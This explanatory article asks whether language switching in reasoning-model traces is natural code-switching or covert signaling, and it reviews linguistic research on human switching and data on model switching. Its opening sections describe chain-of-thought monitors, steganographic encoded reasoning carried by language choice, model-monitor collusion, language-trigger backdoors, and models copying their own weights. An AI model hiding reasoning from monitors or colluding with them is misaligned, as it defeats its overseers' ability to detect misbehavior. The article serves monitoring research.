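# Telling natural language switching from covert signaling in model reasoning traces

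## Why do mixed-language reasoning traces raise the suspicion of hidden messages?

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The trace sometimes changes language partway through, even in the middle of a sentence, which is called language mixing. Bilingual people do something similar when they talk, and linguists, who call the human habit code-switching, have long studied where in a sentence it happens. Language mixing matters to safety researchers because they read traces to catch misbehavior, and text that departs from ordinary usage might carry information they miss.

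*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles both Chinese and English. In one, the model is partway through a geometry problem in English and writes that one height equals another "scaled by the ratio of 相似 triangles". The Chinese word means "similar", in the geometric sense of having the same shape but a different size. Someone who reads both languages can follow the sentence fully, and someone who reads only English could probably guess the missing word. In another example, a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero ends with the English word "undefined".

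Language switching in reasoning traces came to wider public attention in January 2025 through o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. TechSpot reported that o1 would start reasoning in English, switch to Chinese, Persian or another language, and then answer in English, even on tasks as simple as counting. One user, Rishab Jain, complained that o1 had switched to Chinese although no part of their conversation, which was more than five messages long, had been in Chinese. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?* quoted a similar post from 5 January, and OpenAI did not immediately give Gizmodo an explanation.

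Others offered explanations. Clément Delangue, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, suspected the training data and wondered whether the cause was open datasets, a field that Chinese developers dominate. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind pointed to data suppliers, saying that many of the firms that sell expert-level reasoning data to AI labs operate from China. Rohan Paul, an engineer, thought some languages might be more efficient for some problems. Tiezhen Wang, a Hugging Face engineer, compared the model with himself. He does arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is one syllable, but uses English for topics like unconscious bias because he first learned about them in English. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta doubted that the model distinguishes languages at all ("It's all just text to it"). Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said that nobody outside OpenAI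 could check any of these explanations because the system is so opaque.

Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that users of o1 saw a summary of its steps and never the raw trace. The screenshots therefore cannot show where in the trace the language changed, or even whether the Chinese words came from the trace or the summary.

None of these explanations involves a hidden message. People suspect one because of how models learn to write traces and what developers now use the traces for.

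### How a model learns to write a trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A bilingual model's vocabulary includes both languages, so the next token can be Chinese or English. The same term can take more tokens in one language than in the other. Li and colleagues note that in QwQ's vocabulary, "undefined" is a single token, while either of its two usual Chinese equivalents takes two. The English word is also less ambiguous, since one of the Chinese terms can mean "meaningless" and the other can suggest something that nobody has defined yet.

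Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use the trace as a notepad. OpenAI trained o1 to use that notepad at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The most relevant variety here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker tests whether the final result is correct and the model gets a fixed reward if it is. The reward doesn't depend on whether the trace is clear or in English.

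Older training methods encouraged readable prose. Models imitated answers that people had written or selected, mostly in one language for readability, and then received higher scores for answers that people liked. RLVR on its own does not encourage readability, so its reward does not discourage an occasional Chinese word that helps or does no harm. This suggests an innocent origin for language mixing, but the same reward would also not discourage a private code that helped.

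### Why developers read traces

A monitor is a person or a second model that checks traces for misbehavior. When a monitor flags a trace, the developer can block the model's next action, replace it with a safer one, or look more closely. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) described the chain of thought as "a boon for AI safety researchers", but as the title suggests, a trace may not show everything the model was thinking.

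*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Their argument rests on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges near the top can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

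The second premise is that harmful acts, such as sabotaging a project or secretly copying a model's own weights out of its developer's control, would probably take extended planning. If so, some of that planning has to appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues add that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, and that this habit can also expose misbehavior. Traces have contained remarks as plain as "Let's hack". The researchers give the habit less weight because training could remove it.

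The architecture guarantees that information is present in the trace, but not that anyone can understand it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use tokens with meanings that people cannot decode. They thought that models of 2025 did not do so because pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of human text, leaves a strong tendency to use words as people use them. This tendency comes from training rather than the transformer architecture, and they expected that much heavier use of outcome-based reinforcement learning might wear it away. A mixed-language trace draws suspicion because it looks like a visible sign that this tendency has weakened.

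They also left open whether the worst harms need much reasoning, and warned of new architectures that could reason at length without writing anything down. Developers have nevertheless come to rely on monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra had acknowledged a decline in monitorability from the previous model and stated that the company had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning.

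### What would count as a hidden message

A covert signal is information placed in a text so that a reader without the key does not recover it. Steganography hides such a signal inside something that looks ordinary, whereas with encryption anyone can see that there is a secret. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) point out in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that a traditional spy usually has to work a message into an existing text, while a language model generates the text and the message together. Wherever several words would serve the reader equally well, the model's choice among them can carry information.

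When either language would express the same meaning, a model's choice between them can carry a hidden message. Suppose a trace has twenty places where an English or a Chinese word would do equally well, and that Chinese stands for 1 and English for 0. The trace can then carry twenty bits, enough to pick out one item from a list of about a million. Someone who reads both languages could follow the reasoning without noticing the message. However, a change of script is more conspicuous than writing "large" for "big", so this method would hide a message well only once readers had grown used to mixed traces and stopped questioning them.

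Encoded reasoning occurs when a model hides steps of its reasoning in its trace and then uses them to reach its answer. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for it. The reasoning has to be obfuscated, so that the monitor does not detect it, and load-bearing, meaning the model relies on those particular tokens to solve the task.

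Whether a trace is obfuscated in this sense depends on the monitor. Plain Chinese hides a good deal from a monitor that reads only English and nothing from one that reads both, so a better monitor removes some of the apparent secrecy. The requirement that the wording contribute to the answer excludes odd words that make no difference to it. It also excludes a harder case, in which the network does useful work in its layers while it writes but the choice of words is irrelevant, because that hidden work is not in the text.

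*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the trace be unintelligible to the monitor and still useful to the model. An unreadable jumble of scripts could qualify, although nobody would mistake it for ordinary text. The stricter definition, which requires the trace to look innocent, is more useful for mixed-language traces because it separates an obvious jumble from a fluent bilingual sentence that hides a code in the points where it switches languages.

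### Who might be signaling to whom

Encoded reasoning is a hidden message that a model writes for its own later steps. The same network writes and reads the message, so no code has to be agreed on in advance. Skaf and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write the signal and respond to it in parallel. Roger and Greenblatt describe why training might favor this. Training rewards correct answers, but it may also penalize certain intermediate steps for being too long or displeasing the user. A model that disguised those steps could still use them to reach the correct answer without being penalized. If a switch of language encoded such a step, replacing 相似 with "similar" should sometimes change the answer.

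A model might instead signal to another model. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) examines how groups of AI agents could pass on private information or coordinate unwanted behavior through messages that look harmless to their overseers. Reasoning traces could carry such messages because the monitor reading them is often a language model itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists collusion between the monitor and the model it watches among the known ways for monitoring to fail. Such a signal need not affect the sender's own answer, so a test that translates every Chinese word in the trace into English and checks whether the answer changes could miss it.

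The remaining case is a backdoor, a behavior that an outsider plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training data, and later sets off with a trigger phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which three words of Latin turn English output into French. Researchers plant triggers like this because a change of language is a convenient stand-in for the behavior a real attacker would choose. It is harmless and leaves the model useful, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) explains. Of the two language switches in this example, the Latin phrase in the English input is the outsider's signal, and the French output is only its effect. The model need not be hiding any reasoning of its own. An observer could detect the backdoor by noticing that the same change of language follows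 the same phrase each time.

### The proposal, and the explanations it has to separate

Human code-switching is not random. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) contrasts the extensive research on how people switch with the poor understanding of why reasoning models do. The proposal examined here would use the research on people to interpret switching in models. If natural switching follows rules, a switch that breaks them might be evidence of something else.

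The QwQ fragment shows what a rule for mixing languages might look like. The article, preposition and plural ending are English, and the only Chinese word is an adjective, placed where both languages put adjectives. An invented variant, "the ratio 的 similar triangles", uses the Chinese particle 的 in place of "of". In Chinese, the triangles would come before 的 and the ratio after it, so the variant follows the grammar of neither language. A bilingual person would probably not write it. If a model repeatedly wrote phrases like this, a monitor would have reason to investigate, even with no idea what any hidden message might be.

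Such a switch could have three explanations. It might be natural switching, by rules that linguists have not described or that models follow and people do not. It might be language drift, the gradual movement of a model's written reasoning away from ordinary human usage during training. Or it might be covert signaling. Davies and Bearman treat the last two as different failures. Drift breaks the condition that a trace must be in readable human language, and steganography breaks the condition that it must reflect the model's actual computation. They say drift is apparent on inspection, while steganography is invisible to natural reading. Mixed-language text fits this division badly because it is apparent on inspection but may be perfectly readable. The legibility score they recommend measures whether a person with the same languages as the user can follow the trace unaided, so 相似 would count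 against the trace for an English-speaking user but not for a bilingual one, even if the model was doing the same thing.

A rule-breaking switch is evidence of covert signaling only to the extent that covert signaling would produce it more often than the alternatives would. If drifting models and signaling models both broke the rules at one switch in ten, a broken rule would not change the odds between them. The comparison with drift is a particular concern because drift consists of departures from ordinary usage, whereas a model hiding a message would do better to follow the rules.

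## Where and why do bilingual people switch languages?

Judging whether a language switch breaks the rules requires knowing the rules, which linguists have been trying to state since the 1970s. Some of their theories concern where in a sentence bilingual people can switch, and others concern why they switch. The theories about where make more precise predictions than the theories about why, but they have fared poorly when tested. Researchers have also quantified one of the theories about why.

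### Poplack's two constraints

Poplack (1980), in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, analyzed recordings of 20 Puerto Rican residents of one block in East Harlem, New York. Some were equally at home in Spanish and English, and others were much stronger in Spanish. Both groups switched often, including within sentences, and still kept to the grammar of both languages. The linguist Uriel Weinreich had written in 1953 that an ideal bilingual changes languages to suit the situation, but "certainly not within a single sentence". Poplack proposed two constraints to describe how the speakers switched without breaking the grammar of either language.

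Under the equivalence constraint, switches tend to occur where the two languages' word order matches, so that a switch breaks neither language's word-order rules. The free morpheme constraint rules out a switch between a word's stem and a bound morpheme. A morpheme is the smallest part of a word with a meaning or a grammatical job, and a bound morpheme, such as the English ending "-ing", can't stand alone. The constraint excludes "eat-iendo", which attaches the Spanish equivalent of "-ing" to an English verb. Poplack knew of no study that had recorded such a form.

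One of her speakers said "I told him that pa' que la trajera ligero", meaning "I told him that so that he would bring it fast". Here is the sentence beside its all-English and all-Spanish versions:

| English | I | told him | that | so that | he | would bring it | fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | (yo) | le dije | eso | pa' que | (él) | la trajera | ligero |
| As spoken | I | told him | that | pa' que | | la trajera | ligero |

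A speaker can switch between columns but not inside one. "I" lines up with "yo", which Spanish speakers can leave out, so a switch after it would be fine. The next column holds two words because English puts the verb first, "told him", and Spanish puts the pronoun first, "le dije". A switch inside that column would give something like "told le" or "him dije", which breaks the rules of one language or the other. The speaker switched after "that", where a purpose clause can follow in both languages, and stayed in Spanish through "la trajera", where the pronoun order differs again. The sentence also satisfies the free morpheme constraint because no word in it mixes languages. "Trajera", for example, has a Spanish stem and a Spanish ending.

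An earlier researcher, Gingràs, had invented a much stranger sentence: "El man que came ayer wants John comprar a car nuevo", meant as "The man who came yesterday wants John to buy a new car". All 26 Mexican American bilinguals who judged it found it unacceptable.

The sentence has eight switches, and six of them satisfy the equivalence constraint. In both languages, an article comes before its noun ("el man"), and "who" comes after the noun ("man que") and before the verb ("que came"). Both also allow "yesterday" after the verb ("came ayer") and the main verb after that ("ayer wants"), and both put the verb before its object ("comprar a"). The other two switches violate the constraint. "John comprar" fails because English follows "wants" with a person and an infinitive ("wants John to buy"), while Spanish needs a whole clause with its own verb form ("quiere que Juan compre") and doesn't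 allow the infinitive "comprar" there. "Car nuevo" fails because English puts the adjective first. The sentence doesn't violate the free morpheme constraint, since no word combines a stem from one language with an ending from the other.

Gingràs's bilinguals judged the sentence as a whole, so their verdict doesn't show which violation bothered them, or whether eight switches in eleven words were simply too many. A second sentence, which 94 percent accepted, helps a little. "Tell Larry que se calle la boca" ("Tell Larry to shut his mouth") also has a verb followed by an instruction to someone, but the whole instruction is in Spanish and follows Spanish rules.

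One speaker in Poplack's own recordings said "las palabras heavy-duty" ("the heavy-duty words"), with an English adjective after a Spanish noun. Poplack classed this as a violation of the equivalence constraint. Her 1980 wording allows rare exceptions because it describes only where switches "tend to" occur. Sankoff and Poplack (1981), in *A formal grammar for code-switching*, ruled out "palabras heavy-duty" with a stricter constraint, under which the order of the elements on either side of a switch "must be grammatical with respect to both languages involved simultaneously".

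The free morpheme constraint forbids switching languages between a stem and its ending, unless the speaker pronounces the stem as a word in the ending's language. "Flipeando" ("flipping") is acceptable when said with Spanish sounds throughout, but "run-eando", with "run" pronounced as in English, is not. Because this exception depends on pronunciation, it is hard to apply to written text, including reasoning traces.

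Sankoff and Poplack were cautious about how widely the constraints applied. Other Spanish-English and Swedish-English data supported the constraints, as did preliminary work on a few other language combinations. But they didn't know how the free morpheme constraint would work in a language that builds words from long strings of endings, or how the equivalence constraint would apply to languages with very different word orders. They also wrote that whether any such constraint holds depends strongly on social conditions in the community.

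### A frame from one language, words from the other

Poplack treats the two languages as equals. Sankoff and Poplack doubted that heavily mixed sentences have a single base language, and they knew of no consistent procedure for identifying one. Carol Myers-Scotton, who studied Swahili-English speech, took the opposite view. In her 1993 Matrix Language Frame model, one language in each clause (the matrix language) supplies the grammatical frame, and the other (the embedded language) supplies words that go into it.

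Deuchar (2025), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, shows how to identify the matrix language using a sentence recorded in Wales: "oedd 'na fath â ryw alley bach yna", or "there was kind of a little alley there". The verb comes first, as in Welsh, and it is a Welsh verb that agrees with its subject. Welsh is therefore the matrix language, and English contributes only the word "alley".

Sahni (2025), in *Code-Switching in South Asia*, explains the principles behind this procedure. Under the morpheme order principle, when single embedded-language words appear among matrix-language words, the phrase follows the matrix language's word order. Under the system morpheme principle, the matrix language must supply the grammatical parts whose form depends on something outside their own phrase, such as a verb ending that agrees with the subject. Nouns and other content words can come from either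 language, although a further principle blocks embedded words that don't fit the matrix language's requirements.

The East Harlem sentence passes because neither clause mixes languages, so the principles don't apply. "I told him that" is all English and "pa' que la trajera ligero" is all Spanish. Gingràs's sentence fails, as it did under equivalence, but for a narrower reason. The "-s" on "wants" agrees with the subject, which makes English the matrix language of the main clause. If the English frame also covers what John is supposed to buy, "a car nuevo" has the wrong word order. The two principles are harder to apply to "John comprar", which has no finite verb.

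The theories differ on how to fix the sentence. In an English frame, the Matrix Language Frame model would allow "a nuevo car". The equivalence constraint rules out both orders, because each breaks a rule of one language. Poplack could cite informants in two earlier studies who disliked adjective switches in either order. But people do say such things. "Las palabras heavy-duty" breaks the equivalence constraint but fits the frame model, because the English adjective is where the Spanish frame puts adjectives. The Welsh "alley bach" is similar, since "bach" means "little" and English would put it before the noun.

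The model also allows more mixed words. In a Spanish clause, "eat-iendo" would combine an embedded-language stem with a matrix-language ending, and neither of the two main principles excludes that. But the model can be stricter about small grammatical words. On a loose reading, every grammatical word has to come from the matrix language, so the Spanish article in "el man" would be an error in an English frame, though equivalence permits it. The narrower wording above allows it, because the form of "el" depends only on the noun beside it.

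Some of these disagreements are about what counts as a switch. Poplack separates switching from nonce borrowing, in which a speaker borrows a foreign word for the occasion and treats it as a local one. If "alley" is a nonce borrowing, "alley bach" is ordinary Welsh and breaks no rule of switching. Myers-Scotton saw no need for the distinction. It can greatly affect a count of violations, because a researcher can remove many single-word cases by reclassifying them as borrowings.

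Myers-Scotton's principles are strict only within what she called classic code-switching. Stell and Yakpo (2015), in *Code-switching Between Structural and Sociolinguistic Perspectives*, explain that she classified mixing that breaks these principles as composite code-switching, in which both languages help build the frame. She considered it more common than the classic kind in some communities and typical of places where people are losing a language or moving from one to another. So the model forbids certain switches only after someone has decided that the speaker belongs to the classic group, and the same switches may be routine among other speakers.

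### MacSwan's case against special rules

*Précis of a Minimalist Approach to Intrasentential Code Switching* (MacSwan, 2005) challenges these theories with sentences that they allow but bilingual people reject. Bilingual people accept "The students habían visto la película italiana" ("The students had seen the Italian movie") but reject "The students had visto la película italiana", where the switch comes one word later. The theories allow the second sentence because both languages put "had" before "seen", no word mixes morphemes, and everything is in the right position whichever language supplies the frame.

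Another of his examples mixes Spanish with Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico. Speakers accept "él kikoas tlakemetl" ("he will buy clothes"), which has a Spanish pronoun followed by Nahuatl, but they reject "tú tikoas tlakemetl" ("you will buy clothes"). Both sentences switch languages after the pronoun and have the same parts of speech in the same order, so a rule about word order cannot explain why speakers accept only the first.

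MacSwan proposed dropping rules specific to switching: "Nothing constrains code switching apart from the requirements of the mixed grammars." He worked within Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a theory of grammar in which the differences between languages lie in their words. Each word carries requirements, such as agreement in person or number, and a sentence fails if they aren't met. A bilingual person building a mixed sentence draws words from both vocabularies. In MacSwan's notation, if the two grammars are Gx and Gy, the grammar of switching is their union, Gx ∪ Gy. A mixed sentence fails for the same kind of reason as a sentence in one language, so no "third grammar" is needed to govern switching.

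He could also explain why "eat-iendo" sounds wrong, which Poplack had only recorded. Languages apply their rules of pronunciation in a set order. If one language applies rule A before rule B and the other applies B before A, combining them leaves no set order, so a speaker can't use both sound systems within a single word. "Parqueando" ("parking") is fine because Spanish speakers have borrowed the English stem and pronounce the whole word by Spanish rules.

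Under MacSwan's theory, a bad switch is ungrammatical, not just rare. But no short list of forbidden switches works for every pair of languages. Whether a switch is allowed depends on the particular words and on both grammars, so checking one requires a correct, detailed account of each grammar. Even if MacSwan is right, Poplack's work is more useful for checking mixed text against a few simple rules.

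Much of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. MacSwan relies on bilingual people's judgments of sentences. Sankoff and Poplack preferred recordings because they distrusted such judgments, which may reflect what people think they ought to say. In response to similar complaints, MacSwan argued that many cultures admire switching and that linguists have long used judgments to study heavily stigmatized languages. Recordings are also limited, because a form that never appears in them may be impossible or just uncommon.

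In his table of findings, MacSwan marks only one restriction as undisputed, which is that people don't switch between a verb and a small attached pronoun such as the Spanish "le". Some researchers report that people don't switch between an article and its noun, or between a subject pronoun and its verb, but others have examples of both kinds of switch. Researchers also disagree about switching between an auxiliary verb and its participle, as in "had visto", because an Italian-French speaker produced "hanno donné" ("have given"). MacSwan expects such differences between language pairs because the words differ.

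In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, an introduction to what had become the most cited paper in the journal *Linguistics*, Poplack (2013) acknowledged "recurrent and ongoing attacks" on her proposals. Stell and Yakpo judge the search for universal constraints to have been unsuccessful on the whole. Deuchar is more generous and writes that linguists now treat equivalence as making a switch easier. I think this view fits the evidence best, because recorded exceptions rule out a ban, but speakers consistently avoid switching at spots like "told le".

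### Different communities, different habits

Poplack's data came from Spanish and English, which have broadly similar word order. Hindi puts the verb last and uses postpositions, so "in the world" becomes "world in". Sahni compared the two older theories on the Hindi-English sentence "Ram highly qualified hai and he can find a job poori duniya mai", which means "Ram is highly qualified, and he can find a job anywhere in the world".

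Sahni finds that the equivalence constraint can account for the switches. Both languages put an adverb before an adjective, so "highly qualified" can go into a Hindi clause, and the speaker returns to Hindi for "poori duniya mai", where the two languages use different word orders. Sahni still prefers the frame model because it also identifies the host language, which he takes to be Hindi throughout.

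This support is thin because it rests on essentially one sentence, and the analysis can be challenged. The strict 1981 wording should rule out "qualified hai", because "hai" means "is" and English puts "is" before the adjective. Deuchar's procedure would also give a different matrix language for the second clause, where the finite verb is "can" and the order is English. Neither correction weakens Sahni's preference for the frame model, because a Hindi frame easily explains "highly qualified hai", which strict equivalence cannot explain.

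Even people with the same two languages may not mix them alike. Deuchar and her colleagues classified clauses from recorded conversations in three places:

| Community | Clauses that mix languages | Main matrix language of mixed clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Wales (Welsh and English) | 9% | Welsh, in 99% |
| Miami (Spanish and English) | just under 12% | Spanish, in 63% |
| Patagonia, Argentina (Welsh and Spanish) | 5.5% | Welsh, in 90% |

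The Welsh-English figures come from 66,429 clauses. The Miami sample was smaller and included only clauses containing a noun with a determiner such as "the". People switch nouns more than any other words, so the Miami percentage may be too high for a fair comparison. Sampling is less likely to explain the difference in matrix language. Welsh-English speakers who mix almost always build the clause in Welsh, while people in Miami use either language. In a related study of seven Welsh-English children aged about two to two and a half, most of their two-word mixed utterances already had a Welsh frame. Deuchar takes this as a sign that children pick up the local habit from the speech around them.

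The typical form of a switch varies too. Pieter Muysken distinguished insertion, in which a word or phrase from one language goes into the other's grammatical frame, from alternation, in which a stretch of one language follows a stretch of the other. "Alley bach" is an insertion, and the East Harlem sentence about bringing something fast looks like alternation. In a third pattern, congruent lexicalization, words from both languages fill a grammatical structure the languages share. Deuchar, Muysken and a colleague scored switches from three communities against lists of features for each pattern. Insertion scored highest for Welsh and English, and congruent lexicalization for Taiwanese and Mandarin. Mandarin and Tsou, an indigenous language of Taiwan, showed both patterns.

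A baseline for natural switching therefore has to come from a particular group of people. Language models are hard to judge against such a baseline because they learn from the writing of many groups and don't obviously belong to any of them.

### Reasons to switch

The simplest reason bilingual people switch languages is that one language lacks the word they need. In *Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text*, Calvillo, Fang and colleagues (2020) collected 4,740 Chinese sentences containing English from the online forums of Chinese students at three universities in Pennsylvania. Only 1,690 of them used English where Chinese had a clear alternative. Many of the others contained words with no good translation or proper names, such as that of a Pittsburgh bar that may have no Chinese name. Some were discarded because they were incomplete sentences, so the discarded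 share overstates how often Chinese lacked a word, but a large part of everyday mixing clearly has this simple explanation.

People also switch when a word exists in both languages but comes to mind faster in one, as with the Hugging Face engineer who uses the English term for unconscious bias. Weak command of a language is a more extreme version of this. An observer on the East Harlem block noted that some people switched because they didn't know enough Spanish and others because they didn't know enough English.

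Bilinguals with limited proficiency in one language mostly make simple switches. Poplack's less fluent speakers tended to switch between sentences, or to insert an English tag or a single noun into Spanish. A tag such as "you know" can go almost anywhere without breaking the grammar. Fluent bilinguals switched at many different points inside sentences, which requires command of both grammars at once. Sankoff and Poplack add that switches generally came without pauses, repetitions or corrections, as one would expect if the speakers weren't searching for words.

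People also switch languages to organize what they are saying. A switch can set off a quotation, as quotation marks do in writing, and speakers sometimes quote in a language the original speaker didn't use. A switch can also emphasize something. The linguist John Gumperz recorded a speaker who, when asked in Hindi about coming without waiting, said "no" in Hindi, continued in English with "I came to the bus stop", and then gave the time, about nine twenty-five, in Hindi. The speaker used English for what the listener already knew about, the coming, and Hindi for the new fact, the time.

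Sometimes a preceding word seems to set off the switch. Michael Clyne called these trigger words. They include proper names, foreign words that keep their foreign pronunciation, and words that sound the same in both languages, such as Dutch "smal" ("narrow") and English "small". The idea is that such a word belongs to both of the speaker's languages, so saying it makes the other language more active and the next word more likely to come from it. Broersma and de Bot revised the theory in 2006, arguing that people plan speech in whole clauses. They found that a trigger word anywhere in the clause made switching more likely.

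Language choice also reflects speakers' identities and relationships. Blom and Gumperz described Norwegian students, home on vacation, who mixed their local dialect with standard Norwegian. Gumperz took the mixture to express ties to both the village and the university. *Expecting the unexpected* lists saving face and renegotiating a relationship among the other uses of switching. How people switch can also depend on their audience. In an earlier study by Poplack, a fluent bilingual used the more intricate kind of switching mainly with members of her own community.

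Myers-Scotton's markedness model, which is separate from her grammatical one, tries to systematize this. People in a community know which language is normally expected in a situation. Using that language is the unmarked choice and attracts no notice. When a speaker makes a marked choice by using another language, the listener looks for a reason, such as a bid for authority or closeness. In a community whose members identify with two groups at once, constant switching can be the unmarked choice.

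Critics object to the assumption that each language carries a fixed social meaning. Stell and Yakpo point to places, particularly in the postcolonial world, where people mix languages heavily and apparently without noticing. In those places, an individual switch needn't mean anything. The theory also makes few predictions about particular words, so it is hard to test on a given sentence.

### Can unpredictability explain a switch?

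One explanation does make word-by-word predictions. It holds that people tend to switch for words that are hard to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Here P is the probability of the word given what came before it. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

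Myslín and Levy (2015), in *Code-switching and predictability of meaning in discourse*, studied three hours of conversation among five Czech-English bilinguals in California. One speaker, warning a friend off a woman, began a sentence in Czech and ended it by calling her "in need" in English, then added "A potřebuje entertainment" ("And she needs entertainment"). The speaker first expressed the woman's need in English, when it was new information. In the next line, the speaker expressed the need, now already known, in Czech and used English for the new information about what she needed.

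To test whether this was a pattern, Myslín and Levy studied the two oldest speakers, who were the most fluent in both languages, and their favorite kind of switch, a single English word at the end of a Czech phrase. They compared 253 phrases that ended this way with 472 that stayed in Czech to the end. The speakers could supply an English replacement for each final Czech word, so any of these words could in principle have been switched.

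Eleven other Czech-English bilinguals then listened to the conversations with the final words replaced by a tone. They had up to six guesses at each missing word and could answer in either language, so the task measured how predictable the word's meaning was. On average, 25.4% of them guessed a word correctly when the speaker had said it in English, compared with 41.9% when the speaker had said it in Czech.

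That gap could have other causes. For example, English words might more often be nouns. Myslín and Levy therefore fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a switch while holding the others fixed. Less predictable words still had higher odds of a switch. One unit on their unpredictability scale is roughly the difference between a word that seven in ten people guess and a word that nobody guesses. Over that range, the odds rose nearly sixfold for one speaker (coefficient 1.76) and not quite twofold for the other (0.61). The smaller effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

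Other factors also had large effects. If someone had last mentioned a concept in English, the odds of using English for it again were about 2.5 times those for a concept that hadn't come up before. When no younger, American-born speakers were present, the odds of switching to English fell by about two-thirds, as the social theories predict. Speakers were also more likely to use English when the English word was short compared with the Czech one. The final model did not include trigger words, but only about 5% of the phrases contained one, so this is weak evidence against Clyne's theory.

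The study has an obvious weakness, which is that it covers only two people and one kind of switch. Calvillo and colleagues tested the idea on many more writers, in Chinese and English. They faced a problem that affects any measurement of surprisal in mixed-language text. In "洗衣房在basement" ("The laundry room is in the basement"), the English word is surprising partly because English rarely follows Chinese. The switch itself raises the word's surprisal, so that surprisal can't also be used to explain the switch.

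They got around this by having bilingual students translate the English parts into Chinese, then estimating how surprising the Chinese word would have been if the writer had never switched. They measured this with a simple language model, trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the four before it. They matched each translated sentence with one originally written entirely in Chinese that had similar grammar, including the same parts of speech around the point of comparison, which gave 1,476 pairs. Awkward translations could have inflated the surprisal, but native speakers who checked a sample rated the translations about 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and fluency.

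Surprisal predicted switching. An increase of two standard deviations, a large difference within this collection, multiplied the odds of a switch by about 1.45 (a coefficient of 0.37). The length of the Chinese word had a somewhat larger effect (0.47), and sentence length had the largest (0.58). Calvillo and colleagues suggest that long sentences take more effort and leave the writer less able to hold back the other language. A simpler explanation may be that long sentences have more places to switch. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the next word is before it appears, had no detectable effect.

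These effects are reliable but small. The published measures of fit imply that when the full model tries to tell switched sentences from their partners, it gives the correct answer a typical probability of about 51%, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison is deliberately hard, because pairing sentences by grammar removes most of what grammar could contribute. Even so, surprisal describes a tendency across thousands of sentences and is close to useless for judging one switch.

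The two studies also leave open whether switching serves the speaker or the listener. Calvillo and colleagues lean towards the speaker's effort, suggesting that people switch unintentionally when a word is hard to produce. Myslín and Levy lean towards the listener, suggesting that a change to the less common language signals that something unexpected is coming. Their guessers seemed to pick up on such cues, as their first guess was in English 38% of the time when the missing word was English and 24% of the time when it was Czech.

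*Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* tests the effort explanation using Chinese-English forum posts and transcripts of spontaneous speech. It confirms that people switch to English where the Chinese word would have been hard to predict. But the English words they chose were even less predictable than the Chinese alternatives. If predictable words are easier to produce, switching made the speaker's job harder, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation. Speakers plausibly also switch to draw the listener's attention, so some human switches probably carry a signal, though not a hidden one. If the switches in a reasoning trace line up with its most informative words, they match a pattern also found in people.

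## When and why do reasoning models switch languages?

Reasoning models switch languages in at least two ways. Sometimes they put a foreign word or phrase into a sentence, as in "the ratio of 相似 triangles". At other times they do most of their reasoning in a different language from the question. Researchers call both language mixing, but a method for counting one can miss the other.

### Switches at each stage of training

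Li and colleagues gave models MATH500, a set of 500 high-school and early undergraduate math problems, in both Chinese and English, and counted switches between the two languages in the answers. Their program first removes text that belongs to neither language, such as formulas, digits, function names like "sin" and single letters. It then divides the rest into runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, and counts each change from one to the other as a switch. One English word inside a Chinese sentence therefore counts as two switches, one in and one out. The name "Cauchy" in a Chinese sentence about Cauchy's equation also counts as two, although a Chinese mathematician might write it that way too.

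These are the results for the Chinese versions of the problems:

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Average switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human-selected and human-rated answers | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
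| DeepSeek-V3 | Human-selected and human-rated answers | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a reward for staying in one language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

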